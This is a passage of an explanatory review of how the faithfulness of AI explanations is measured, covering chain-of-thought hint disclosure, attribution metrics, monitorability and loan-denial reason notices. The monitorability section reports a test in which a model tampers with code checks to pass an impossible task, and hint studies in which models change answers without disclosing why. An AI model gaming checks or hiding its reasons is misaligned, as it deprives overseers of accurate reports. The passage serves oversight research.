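Judging from the examples in Young's paper, the gap plausibly comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and giving it as a reason, but Young did not count how many disagreements this explains. The judges also use different language models, and Young shortened the reasoning to 4,000 characters for the panel. Giving one language model the same texts with two sets of instructions, one for each standard, would isolate the effect of the standard.

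Sonnet can also be the more lenient judge. Young describes a text that calls an answer "most consistent with the expected format". The panel's keywords don't match this phrase, but Sonnet treats it as an indirect reference to the tags. That reading may be correct, or the text may not acknowledge the tags at all.

Young's paper is a single-author preprint. He acknowledges that he had no human labels to check the judges against, and he also had no models whose reasons were already known. Such checks seem to matter, since most of the texts that Zaman and Srivastava's judge flagged as acknowledgements were not. Part of the gap in Young's study could therefore come from ordinary mistakes by the judges.

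Young recommends reporting a range of results from several judges, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. This is better than a single number reported without its method. But if the judges answer different questions, the range is not a margin of error around one true rate. Readers would learn more from two figures, one for texts that mention the hint and one for texts that give it as a reason.

### Noise, faulty measures and different targets

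Two measures may disagree because of noise, a fault in one of them, or a difference in what they measure. Researchers can estimate noise by repeating a measurement. They can also check the direction of the disagreements, since random errors by two equally strict judges should fall about equally on both sides. Under the professor hint, the disagreements split 883 to 2, which doesn't fit that pattern. The split of 313 to 230 under the grader hint is closer to even, so random error is a more plausible explanation there.

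To find a fault in a measure, researchers need a case where they already know the right explanation. Wang and Wang built one to test the Pointing Game, which checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box people have drawn around the object. They trained a linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which the exact contribution of every pixel is known. They then changed it so that the top left pixel contributed most to the score of every digit. Because this raised all the scores equally, the predictions stayed the same. The attribution was exactly right before and after the change, but its Pointing Game result fell from 100% to 0%. The Pointing Game measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches where people expect the evidence to be.

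However, a known answer has to be about the model. In a case study, *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compares the part of a graph that determines its correct label with an altered part that contains no information about the label. Two standard measures gave the altered part the better score. The paper treats this as an error, and it probably is one if the network learned the intended pattern. But if the network reached the correct label in another way, the part that determines the label would not be the right explanation of the network's output.

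If neither noise nor a fault explains the disagreement, the measures probably quantify different things. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness quantify different things, so they could score different words highest in the film review without either being wrong. Shanklin and colleagues think most differences between attribution measures arise because the measures define different quantities, rather than estimating the same one with different errors. More data would not make such measures agree. Similarly, Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation used.

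Agreement can be misleading too, especially when measures share an assumption. In Tomsett and colleagues' results, the measures that agreed most consistently were two versions of the same deletion curve. Both versions removed the same pixels in the same order and differed only in the replacement colour. If removing those pixels disturbs the network for reasons unrelated to their importance, both versions will be wrong. Young's three judges also share a limitation, because they are given only the text. Suppose a model would have switched from Jupiter to Saturn after any change to the prompt, and then writes that it is following the professor. All three judges could accept this explanation, even though the switch did not depend on the professor's opinion.

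## Other properties reported as faithfulness

Measuring different properties does little harm as long as the results have different names. Confusion arises when a paper cites the broad definition of faithfulness, runs a narrow test, and reports the result simply as faithfulness. Papers have reported self-consistency and the disclosure of hints as faithfulness, along with properties even further from the definition.

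*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness but measures a different property, because nobody can observe a model's internal computation directly. It measures the normalised simulatability gain, which is how much the reasoning helps a second model predict the first model's output. The methods make this clear, but someone who reads only the title will take the result to be about the internal computation.

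### Overlap with human-marked words

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, train models to select rationales and judge the rationales by token F1, which measures overlap with the words that people marked. With $R$ for the model's rationale and $H$ for the human one,

$$\text{token F1} = \frac{2\,|R \cap H|}{|R| + |H|},$$

where the bars count words. If the model and the annotators each mark ten words and have four in common, the score is 8/20, or 0.4. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model used the words in $R$, so token F1 measures plausibility, as DeYoung and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the data, acknowledge.

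An example from the same paper shows how the two properties differ. A model classifies a film review as negative and marks the phrase "received a lukewarm response". Yue and colleagues call this a shortcut, because the phrase tends to occur in reviews of bad films but a person judging the film would not go by other people's opinions. Marking it therefore lowers the token F1. However, the predictor in this design receives only the marked words, so the highlight correctly shows which words it had available. Highlighting the words that people preferred would have raised the score but misrepresented what this model used.

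The comparison between designs has the same problem, because the design with the weaker guarantee of faithfulness scored higher. On film reviews, a model trained on human rationales scored 40.2 out of 100, while models that had never seen them scored between 27.5 and 29.1. As Yue and colleagues describe the supervised approach, the model learns to mark the words humans prefer as one task and to classify the whole text as another, so nothing forces its classification to depend on the words it marks.

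Yue and colleagues' own method trains the predictor to treat known shortcuts as uninformative, and it reached a token F1 of 37.4 with a quarter of the human rationales. The training may have changed which words the model uses, in which case the new highlights could be both plausible and faithful. But token F1 would rise just as much if the model had stopped highlighting the shortcut while still using it. Deleting the "lukewarm" phrase and checking whether the verdict changes would help distinguish these cases.

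Other papers keep the measures separate. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) reports agreement with annotators separately from sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and accepts that people may want human-like rationales even when these don't match the network's reasoning. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applies the automatic measures to human rationales from six datasets. It finds that both can fail to work as intended, which is another reason not to substitute one for the other.

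### Users' success at a task

Explanations can help people do their work without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that explains each answer with a heat map. The map highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with the more sensible highlights and perform better as a result.

Suppose the model answers yes/no questions with 80% accuracy, and its explanations highlight commas exactly when its answer is wrong. A user who reverses those answers will be right 100% of the time, even though the highlights give no information about how the model reached its answers. This is an extreme case, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between the plausibility of explanations and the accuracy of the model will improve users' performance. Hase and Bansal's participants instead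 had to predict the model's output, including its mistakes.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) illustrates the same point with real data. The paper bases its claim of faithfulness on how its model is built, but it also includes a user study in which crowd workers labelled examples using rationales from several sources. With rationales that people had written for the dataset, the workers were right 99% of the time on film reviews and 87% on reading-comprehension questions. Those rationales did not come from a model, so they had no model to be faithful to. The accuracy figures therefore measure how useful the selected words are to a reader and are not evidence of faithfulness.

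### Stability under small changes

Jacovi and Goldberg's survey counts robustness tests, which rely on the prediction assumption, among the tests of faithfulness. Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, treat robustness as a separate property and collect the formulas for it. With $E(x)$ for the explanation of the input $x$, two of them are

$$\text{max-sensitivity} = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|E(x') - E(x)\|, \qquad \text{local stability} = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \frac{\|E(x) - E(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}.$$

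Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a distance $r$ of the input. Local stability divides each change by the distance from the input, so a high value means an unstable explanation, despite the name. Both can depend on a single unusual point, so researchers sometimes use the average change instead.

Neither formula includes the model's output. A lender's risk score might be the larger of two numbers, $x_1$ for missed payments and $x_2$ for debt. The table compares two ways of explaining the score to two nearly identical applicants.

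| Applicant $(x_1, x_2)$ | Risk score | Gradient attribution | Constant attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.50) | 0.51 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.50, 0.51) | 0.51 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The gradient is right for both applicants, since a slight change in the first applicant's debt or the second applicant's missed payments would not change the score. But the gradient attribution changes by 1.41 when the input changes by 0.014, a ratio of 100, so its local stability is 100 or worse. The constant attribution gets a perfect 0 on both measures but is wrong for both applicants.

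Chen and colleagues add that if developers force the local stability value to be low, the explanation also stops responding to small changes that alter the prediction. As $r$ shrinks, local stability approaches the rate at which the explanation changes, which is zero for the constant attribution whatever the model does. Chen and colleagues mistakenly write that it approaches the size of the model's gradient.

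*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) describes a noise test that Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed for models that produce an answer and an explanation together. They add random noise to the model's inputs and check whether the answers and explanations deteriorate at the same noise levels. A constant explanation would fail because it would stay the same under noise that changed the answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues present a match as a necessary condition for faithfulness, but it is otherwise weak evidence, since enough noise makes the input unreadable even for two unrelated processes.

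### One name for several quantities

Chen and colleagues wrote their survey because researchers used different terms for the same quantity and the same term for different quantities. For example, some researchers call a quantity robustness and others call it stability. Using the same term for different quantities is harder to notice, because two papers can seem to report on the same property.

| Term | One quantity it names | Another quantity it names |
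|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How far the explanation moves when the input changes slightly | In "sensitivity-n", whether the attributions of any $n$ inputs add up to the effect of removing them |
| Robustness | How little the explanation moves when the input changes slightly | How large a change to the top-ranked inputs it takes to change the model's classification |
| Completeness | Whether all the attributions add up to the model's output minus its output on a baseline input | Whether a set of concepts is enough to predict the correct label |

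For attributions $\phi_i$ and a baseline input $x_0$, completeness requires

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_0).$$

The concept version comes from work by Yeh and colleagues on explanations that describe an input by higher-level features, such as whether an animal has wings. If $a_f$ is the model's accuracy, $a_c$ the best accuracy anyone can get from the concepts alone and $a_r$ the accuracy of guessing, the score is

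$$\frac{a_c - a_r}{a_f - a_r}.$$

Chen and colleagues rename this "concept-faithfulness", but the new name is also misleading, because the score does not compare the concepts' predictions with the model's. It also depends on the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg exclude from tests of faithfulness. If the concepts' predictions and the model's are each right 90% of the time, the score is a perfect 1, even though they could be wrong on different inputs and so disagree on 20% of all inputs.

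The way Chen and colleagues sort measures by the error they detect is also open to question. They class sufficiency as a test for false negatives (important inputs that the explanation leaves out) and comprehensiveness as a test for false positives (unimportant inputs that it includes). In the film classifier, where either "superb" or "wonderful" was enough, {"superb"} had a comprehensiveness of 0 because "wonderful" was missing. Adding "wonderful" raised it to 0.6, and adding a dozen irrelevant words would not have lowered it again. So omissions also lower comprehensiveness, and irrelevant words lower it only if the evaluator fixes the length of the rationale, so that each irrelevant word takes the place of a relevant one.

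### Agreement with a source document

Researchers who work on summarisation use "faithful" for a relation between two texts. A summary is faithful if the original document supports everything in it. The word has the same meaning in work on retrieval, where a model answers questions using documents that a search has found. Evaluators commonly split the output into separate claims and compute

$$\text{source-faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the document supports}}{\text{all claims in the output}}.$$

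If the document supports four of an answer's five claims, the answer scores 80%. This is a sensible test for invented facts, but the evaluator doesn't need to know anything about the model that wrote the answer, and could score a person's answer the same way.

Suppose a model receives an encyclopedia page and has to name the most populous US county. It answers "Los Angeles County" and explains that it found this in the second paragraph. The second paragraph does contain the fact, so the answer is faithful to its source, and a reader who checked would be reassured. But if the model had learned the fact in training and answered without using the page, its explanation would be false.

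Conversely, a model that misread the paragraph might answer "Orange County" and score 0, yet accurately report that it relied on that paragraph. The term "contextual faithfulness" makes confusion more likely, because Tutek and colleagues use it for a model's reliance on its own written reasoning, while readers who work on retrieval may take it to mean agreement with the documents in the prompt.

### Monitorability

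With monitorability, researchers mostly make the reverse substitution, offering results about faithfulness as evidence that people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. Meek and colleagues (2025) combined faithfulness and verbosity into a single monitorability score. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 proposal for what developers should publish, lists faithfulness as one of four indicators of monitorability, along with naturalness, detection and uplift. In its audit, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

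Developers' definitions are narrower. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, released by OpenAI in December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. The paper states that this does not require the written reasoning to reflect the internal process. Monitorability also depends on the monitor. A model that reasons faithfully in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French.

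*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measures two components of monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. The explanation that fossilised wood indicates a forest could score well on both, because a reader can follow its steps to "forest", even though it omits the professor's suggestion that changed the answer.

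One of Guan and colleagues' tests gives a model a coding task that it cannot complete honestly. If its code passes the checks, the model must have tampered with them, so the evaluators know that it cheated. In one run, the model considered a trick and wrote that it was "arguably cheating", which is enough for a monitor to flag the run. If the model had cheated only because the prompt mentioned a deadline that evening, and its reasoning never referred to the deadline, a hint test with the deadline as the hint would count the reasoning as unfaithful, but the monitor would still catch the cheating.

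To score a monitor, Guan and colleagues multiply the share of positive cases it flags (the true positive rate, TPR) by the share of negative cases it leaves alone (the true negative rate, TNR):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

Random guessing scores 0.25 on g-mean². Suppose 90 of 100 runs contain misconduct and a monitor flags all 100. F1, calculated from the flagged and guilty runs, would be 180/190, or about 0.95, while g-mean² would be 0 because the monitor cleared none of the innocent runs. A disclosure rate does not penalize false positives, since it is calculated only from cases where the hint had an influence.

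Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether success at monitoring is evidence of faithfulness. They gave DeepSeek-14B questions with a false expert endorsement and asked another model to identify the answers that had changed. It was right in all 22 cases. But every changed answer was the endorsed one and every unchanged answer was correct, so a rule using only the final answers did equally well. The result would have been the same if the reasoning had been false or blank. In Guan and colleagues' much broader set of tests, monitors that read only the reasoning did significantly better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, so the reasoning often does help. However, reasoning that helps a monitor detect what the model did may not accurately explain why the model did it.

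Monitoring can also fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues asked a jury of three language models to grade DeepSeek-14B's analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its grades were right 42% of the time, compared with the 53% it would have achieved by marking every analysis correct. In one analysis, the model claimed that null characters hidden in text would make a program reserve too little memory. This was wrong because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same null character. The jury accepted the analysis, but a human expert rejected it. The jury had everything it needed to check the claim, so its mistake did not depend on whether the reasoning reflected the model's computation.

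## Whether faithfulness is one property or several

Token F1 measures plausibility, so a paper that reports it as faithfulness has mislabeled it. The conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness is harder to explain. DeYoung and colleagues designed both metrics to test faithfulness, and both depend on the model's behavior, yet they can give their best scores to different highlights of the same film review. "Faithfulness" might name several properties, or researchers might be testing one property in conflicting ways.

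### Three readings of the disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues use ideas from social science research on measurement to separate three possible sources of disagreement.

| Reading | What the disagreement is about | What we should expect to see | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival concepts | Which facts about a model can make an explanation faithful | People dismiss each other's evidence as irrelevant | An argument about the concept |
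| One requirement, specified in different ways | What the explanation claims, and for which inputs | Measures conflict even when everyone computes them exactly | A decision about what the explanation is for |
| Imperfect indicators of one quantity | How accurately each method measures it | Results converge as the methods improve | Checks against cases with known answers |

People can agree on a general description of fairness and still have rival concepts of it. Two people could agree that a fair lender treats people as they deserve. One may think this only requires applying the same criteria to everyone, while the other thinks that approval rates for different groups matter too. Parcalabescu and Frank come close to saying that there are rival concepts of faithfulness as well, because they hold that evidence about outputs alone can't establish that an explanation is faithful.

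Young makes a similar claim about chains of thought. He attributes his judges' disagreement to "distinct constructs that happen to share the same label" rather than to measurement error. But in the same paragraph he describes the judges as applying a shared criterion in different ways, which is closer to one requirement with several specifications. He also applies the claim to three disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1: 39% from Chen and colleagues (2025), and 74.8% and 94.8% from his own judges. But the first two both came from judges based on Claude Sonnet, and the studies differed in other ways, so the gap between them is weak evidence of different constructs.

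When researchers rank measures by accuracy, as Chan and colleagues did with diagnosticity, they treat the measures as imperfect indicators of the same property. In the film review example, "superb" has the smaller sufficiency gap and "funny" has the higher comprehensiveness. Imperfect measurement can't explain this conflict, because we know everything about the invented classifier and both measures are exact. Treating measures as imperfect indicators fits cases where evaluators have agreed on an average and estimate it from different samples.

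Each of the three readings can be true of different disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues argue that, for feature attributions and rationales, most of the conflict comes from researchers specifying the same requirement in different ways.

### Comparisons, scores and combinations

To support this, Shanklin and colleagues break each measure down into three choices. The evaluator chooses which altered inputs $x'$ to compare with the original input $x$, how to score each comparison, and how to combine the scores. With $e$ for the explanation and $s$ for the model's score for its original output, they write

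$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big], \qquad \Sigma = \langle \nu, \ell, \mathcal{A} \rangle.$$

Here $\nu$ is the distribution from which the evaluator draws comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ is the scoring rule, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by taking their mean. They call the formula the faithfulness functional and the three choices together a specification, $\Sigma$. A higher value always means a more faithful explanation.

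Sufficiency needs only one comparison, with the text reduced to the rationale $R$:

$$x' = x_R, \qquad \ell = s(x') - s(x), \qquad \mathcal{A} = \text{mean}.$$

For the rationale {"superb"}, the film classifier's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so $\ell = -0.3$, which is the sufficiency gap with its sign reversed.

Infidelity needs a comparison for each perturbation $I$, and its scoring rule penalises wrong predictions:

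$$x' = x - I, \qquad \ell = -\big(s(x) - s(x') - \phi \cdot (x - x')\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{A} = \text{mean}.$$

Deleting words in pairs tests the attribution (0, 0, 0.3) for "superb", "wonderful" and "funny". The attribution predicts no change when "superb" and "wonderful" are deleted, but the score falls by 0.6, which gives that pair −0.36. The predictions for the other two pairs are exact, so each gets 0 and the mean is −0.12.

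Evaluators use the explanation to choose which altered input to test when they measure sufficiency, whereas for infidelity they test every attribution on the same altered inputs and treat its values as predictions of how the model's output will change.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in this way and sort them into three groups.

| Group | What a faithful explanation has to do | Measures |
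|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity; the correlation that Bhatt and colleagues proposed |
| Dependence | Identify features whose disturbance moves the score | Comprehensiveness; AOPC; prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | Identify features that keep the score high, or leave out only features whose disturbance doesn't matter | Sufficiency; the insertion curve, which restores parts of a blurred image in order of importance; prediction gap on unimportant features |

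One prediction gap disturbs the top-ranked features and the other disturbs the rest, for example with random noise. Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same rule to score comparisons and combine the scores in the same way, so they differ only in the comparisons they use. Each rewritten measure ranks every pair of explanations as the original does, so the rewriting doesn't hide any of the disagreement.

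A measure has to meet four conditions to fit the formula.

1. The evaluator doesn't consult the model further when choosing the altered inputs.
2. The scoring rule uses the model only through its scores for the original and altered inputs, and must use at least one of them.
3. The combined result depends only on the individual scores, and in an ordinary average it never falls when one of them rises.
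4. The explanation affects either the comparisons or the scoring rule.

The second condition excludes token F1 and stability measures, since neither uses the model's scores. ROAR doesn't fit the formula either, because it retrains the model.

But the conditions don't define faithfulness. If an evaluator reversed the sign of comprehensiveness, the new measure would still meet all four conditions, and the best highlight would be one whose words made no difference to the score. That would be a sensible test if the highlight meant "these words can be ignored". So an evaluator has to decide what an explanation means before using the formula to test it.

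### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on the formula. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and we can assess an explanation's accuracy only if it makes a definite claim. Highlights and attributions can each be read as making several different claims. The requirement of faithfulness doesn't determine which of these claims an explanation makes, so its purpose and use must determine that.

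Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement that explanations be faithful vague and incomplete, and listed eight claims that people could attribute to a single highlight. For example, they could take it to mean that the marked text supports the decision, is sufficient for it, or includes all the information that informed it. Some of the claims are incompatible, because the model can't have selected the text both before and after deciding.

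They also describe uses of explanations that require different claims. Suppose a model classifies a review of a book holder as positive, and someone wants to show that the product's sturdiness played no part. A highlight that leaves out "sturdy" shows this only if it includes everything that informed the decision. A developer looking for the cause of a mistake may instead want to know whether the model looked at the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones.

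Jacovi and Goldberg interpret an explanation according to what readers will take it to mean. Shanklin and colleagues instead ask what would justify attributing a particular claim to it. The two approaches can give different answers when readers expect something that the explanation was never supposed to provide.

The argument is strongest for a heat map that comes without instructions for reading it. But a method's designer can give its output a definite meaning before anyone uses it. A gradient, for example, has a correct value for each input, which anyone with access to the model can check. How the reader uses it then determines only whether the gradient is the information they need.

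### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their account on the notices in which American lenders give their principal reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these notices. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, requires the reasons to be accurate and forbids lenders that use credit scoring systems to leave out any principal reason. A short label such as "length of residence" is enough to state a reason.

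A 2026 rule left these requirements in place. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", which concerned neutral policies that put protected groups at a disadvantage. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, lists the same three subjects and gives July 21, 2026 as the rule's effective date. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* describes one lawsuit against the changes, with written arguments due until January 2027. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announces a second.

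According to Shanklin and colleagues, the CFPB stated in a 2022 circular that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty to give accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025, but the duty remains.

Their case study is a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk among the factors, and names those with the largest shares. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure.

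The procedure measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. On this scale, the risk score of the loan applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of credit is

$$s = s_{\text{reference}} + 4\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{short history and heavy use}] + 3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{missed payments}] + 2.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{inquiries}].$$

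Adding 4 to the log-odds of default multiplies the odds by about 55. Because Shapley values give each joint factor only 2, a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. The table compares this notice with two others.

| Factors in the notice | Average Shapley value | Average fall when the applicant corrects only one | Fall when the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|---|
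| Missed payments, inquiries | **2.75** | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Short history, heavy use | 2 | **4** | 4 |
| Heavy use, missed payments | 2.5 | 3.5 | **7** |

Each notice is the best by one standard. The notice that names the largest shares of the difference is best by Shapley values. Someone who can correct only one problem would gain the most by correcting either joint factor. Correcting either one removes the full 4, so naming both wastes a reason. Someone who can correct two problems would gain the most by correcting one joint factor and the missed payments.

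The lender could avoid this conflict by listing all four factors. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number, although it considers more than four unlikely to help. The conflict would return if there were more than four factors.

Shanklin and colleagues find reasons for and against dividing the joint effect of 4. Dividing it avoids counting it twice, but Congress intended the notices partly to help applicants find errors and improve their applications, which favours naming the factors whose correction would lower the score most. They don't make this a general rule, because it fails when either of two problems can trigger a penalty. They conclude that anyone who uses Shapley values here must justify choosing which reasons to list by their shares of responsibility.

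The CFPB's examples compare the applicant's score on each factor with other applicants' average score on the same factor. This works well for a scorecard that adds up points, and if the effects in the table added up, all three columns would select the same notice. With a joint penalty, however, neither factor has a separate score to compare, so the examples don't settle the question.

The examples also allow a lender to compare an applicant's scores with either the average among applicants who barely passed or the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for credit history and 20 for debt. If those who barely passed average 30 and 35, credit history is the larger shortfall, by 20 points to 15. If all applicants average 15 and 32, debt is the larger, by 12 to 5. Two lenders could therefore comply while naming different principal reasons for the same scores.

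Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference near the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and the applicant therefore needs to know where the application fell short of the standard for approval. This is a good argument about the purpose of a notice, but the CFPB's interpretation supports it only partly, since it also permits the average of all applicants as a reference. Nair and colleagues' procedure also allows a reference at the threshold, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

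### Circuits and written reasoning

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight measures don't reflect rival concepts, because all of them test an explanation's claim against the model's scores. But the second condition excludes measures that use other evidence about the model, so the agreement among these eight doesn't show that everyone who uses the word "faithfulness" means the same thing.

The formula leaves out how a model computes its scores, which is where the sorting algorithms differ. If two models give the same score for every input, any explanation will get the same result for both on all eight measures. If one worked like merge sort and the other like insertion sort, a description that was true of one would be false of the other, and none of the measures could detect the difference. Anyone who wants faithfulness to distinguish the two needs a concept that the formula can't express.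 Shanklin and colleagues mention a possible rival concept, which requires the model's internal computation to run through the explanation. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, and it is well supported within those limits.

The formula could easily be extended to circuits, but this would reveal little about whether circuits and highlights are faithful in the same sense. The evaluator would alter the network instead of the input. Mean ablation and resample ablation would then be different comparisons, and averaging before or after computing a percentage would be different ways of combining scores. Those choices do look like specifications, as Miller and colleagues' results suggest. However, the same form also fits a driving test, which consists of set manoeuvres, marks and a total.

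Unlike a heat map, written reasoning already makes claims. "I chose Saturn because the professor suggested it" can be false however people use it. The intended use matters more when judging what the text leaves out. If people read the reasoning to predict how the model will answer when the professor suggests something else, the text is inadequate if it doesn't mention the suggestion. It may still be adequate if they only want to check whether the stated steps support the answer. Part of the dispute between Barez and colleagues and Zaman and Srivastava could therefore be about what the text is for. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection is different, because settling that question wouldn't make outputs sufficient evidence about the internal process.

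### What a report should state

Whether faithfulness is one property or several, readers need the same information to check a result. They need to know which claim was tested, because a highlight can pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity. They need to know which comparisons were made, because an attribution can be exact for single deletions and wrong for pairs. They also need the scoring rule, including how the evaluator combines scores and treats ties, because these choices were enough to bring some measures' diagnosticity close to zero. If a person or a language model interprets the text, readers need to know who the judge was and what instructions it had. Young recommends publishing a language model's full prompt and applying at least two judges to the same data.

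The report also has to state the inference, meaning what the evaluator concludes from the score. The table gives these items for a loan notice and for one result from Young's study.

| What to state | Two reasons in a loan notice | Disclosure rate of 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Correcting both factors would lower the applicant's risk more than correcting any other two | When a hint changes the answer, the reasoning gives the hint as a reason |
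| Comparisons | Every pair of factors, replaced with values from a reference applicant at the approval threshold | 1,308 cases in which a hint moved the answer to the suggested option |
| Scoring rule | Fall in the log-odds for each pair; the notice passes if no other pair has a larger fall | 1 if the reasoning gives the hint as a reason and 0 if it doesn't, then the average |
| Judge | None, since the lender's model supplies the scores | Claude Sonnet 4, with its full instructions |
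| Inference | Which two problems an applicant who can correct two should address | How often someone reading such reasoning would learn that the hint had been a reason |

The loan result wouldn't show how the model combines the factors internally. The disclosure rate doesn't show whether the answer depended on the written reasoning, or how often the model would mention other kinds of influence.

A complete report can still mislead if the evaluator chooses the claim after seeing the results. Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures can conflict, using a model with four inputs and a score of 20. The first column gives three attributions of that score. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two inputs with the highest attributions.

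| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The developer of any of the three could truthfully call it the most faithful on a published measure. Similarly, a lender could try several reference profiles and keep one that leaves an awkward factor off the notice. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to justify their specification as well as report it. Readers would also need to know whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the scores.
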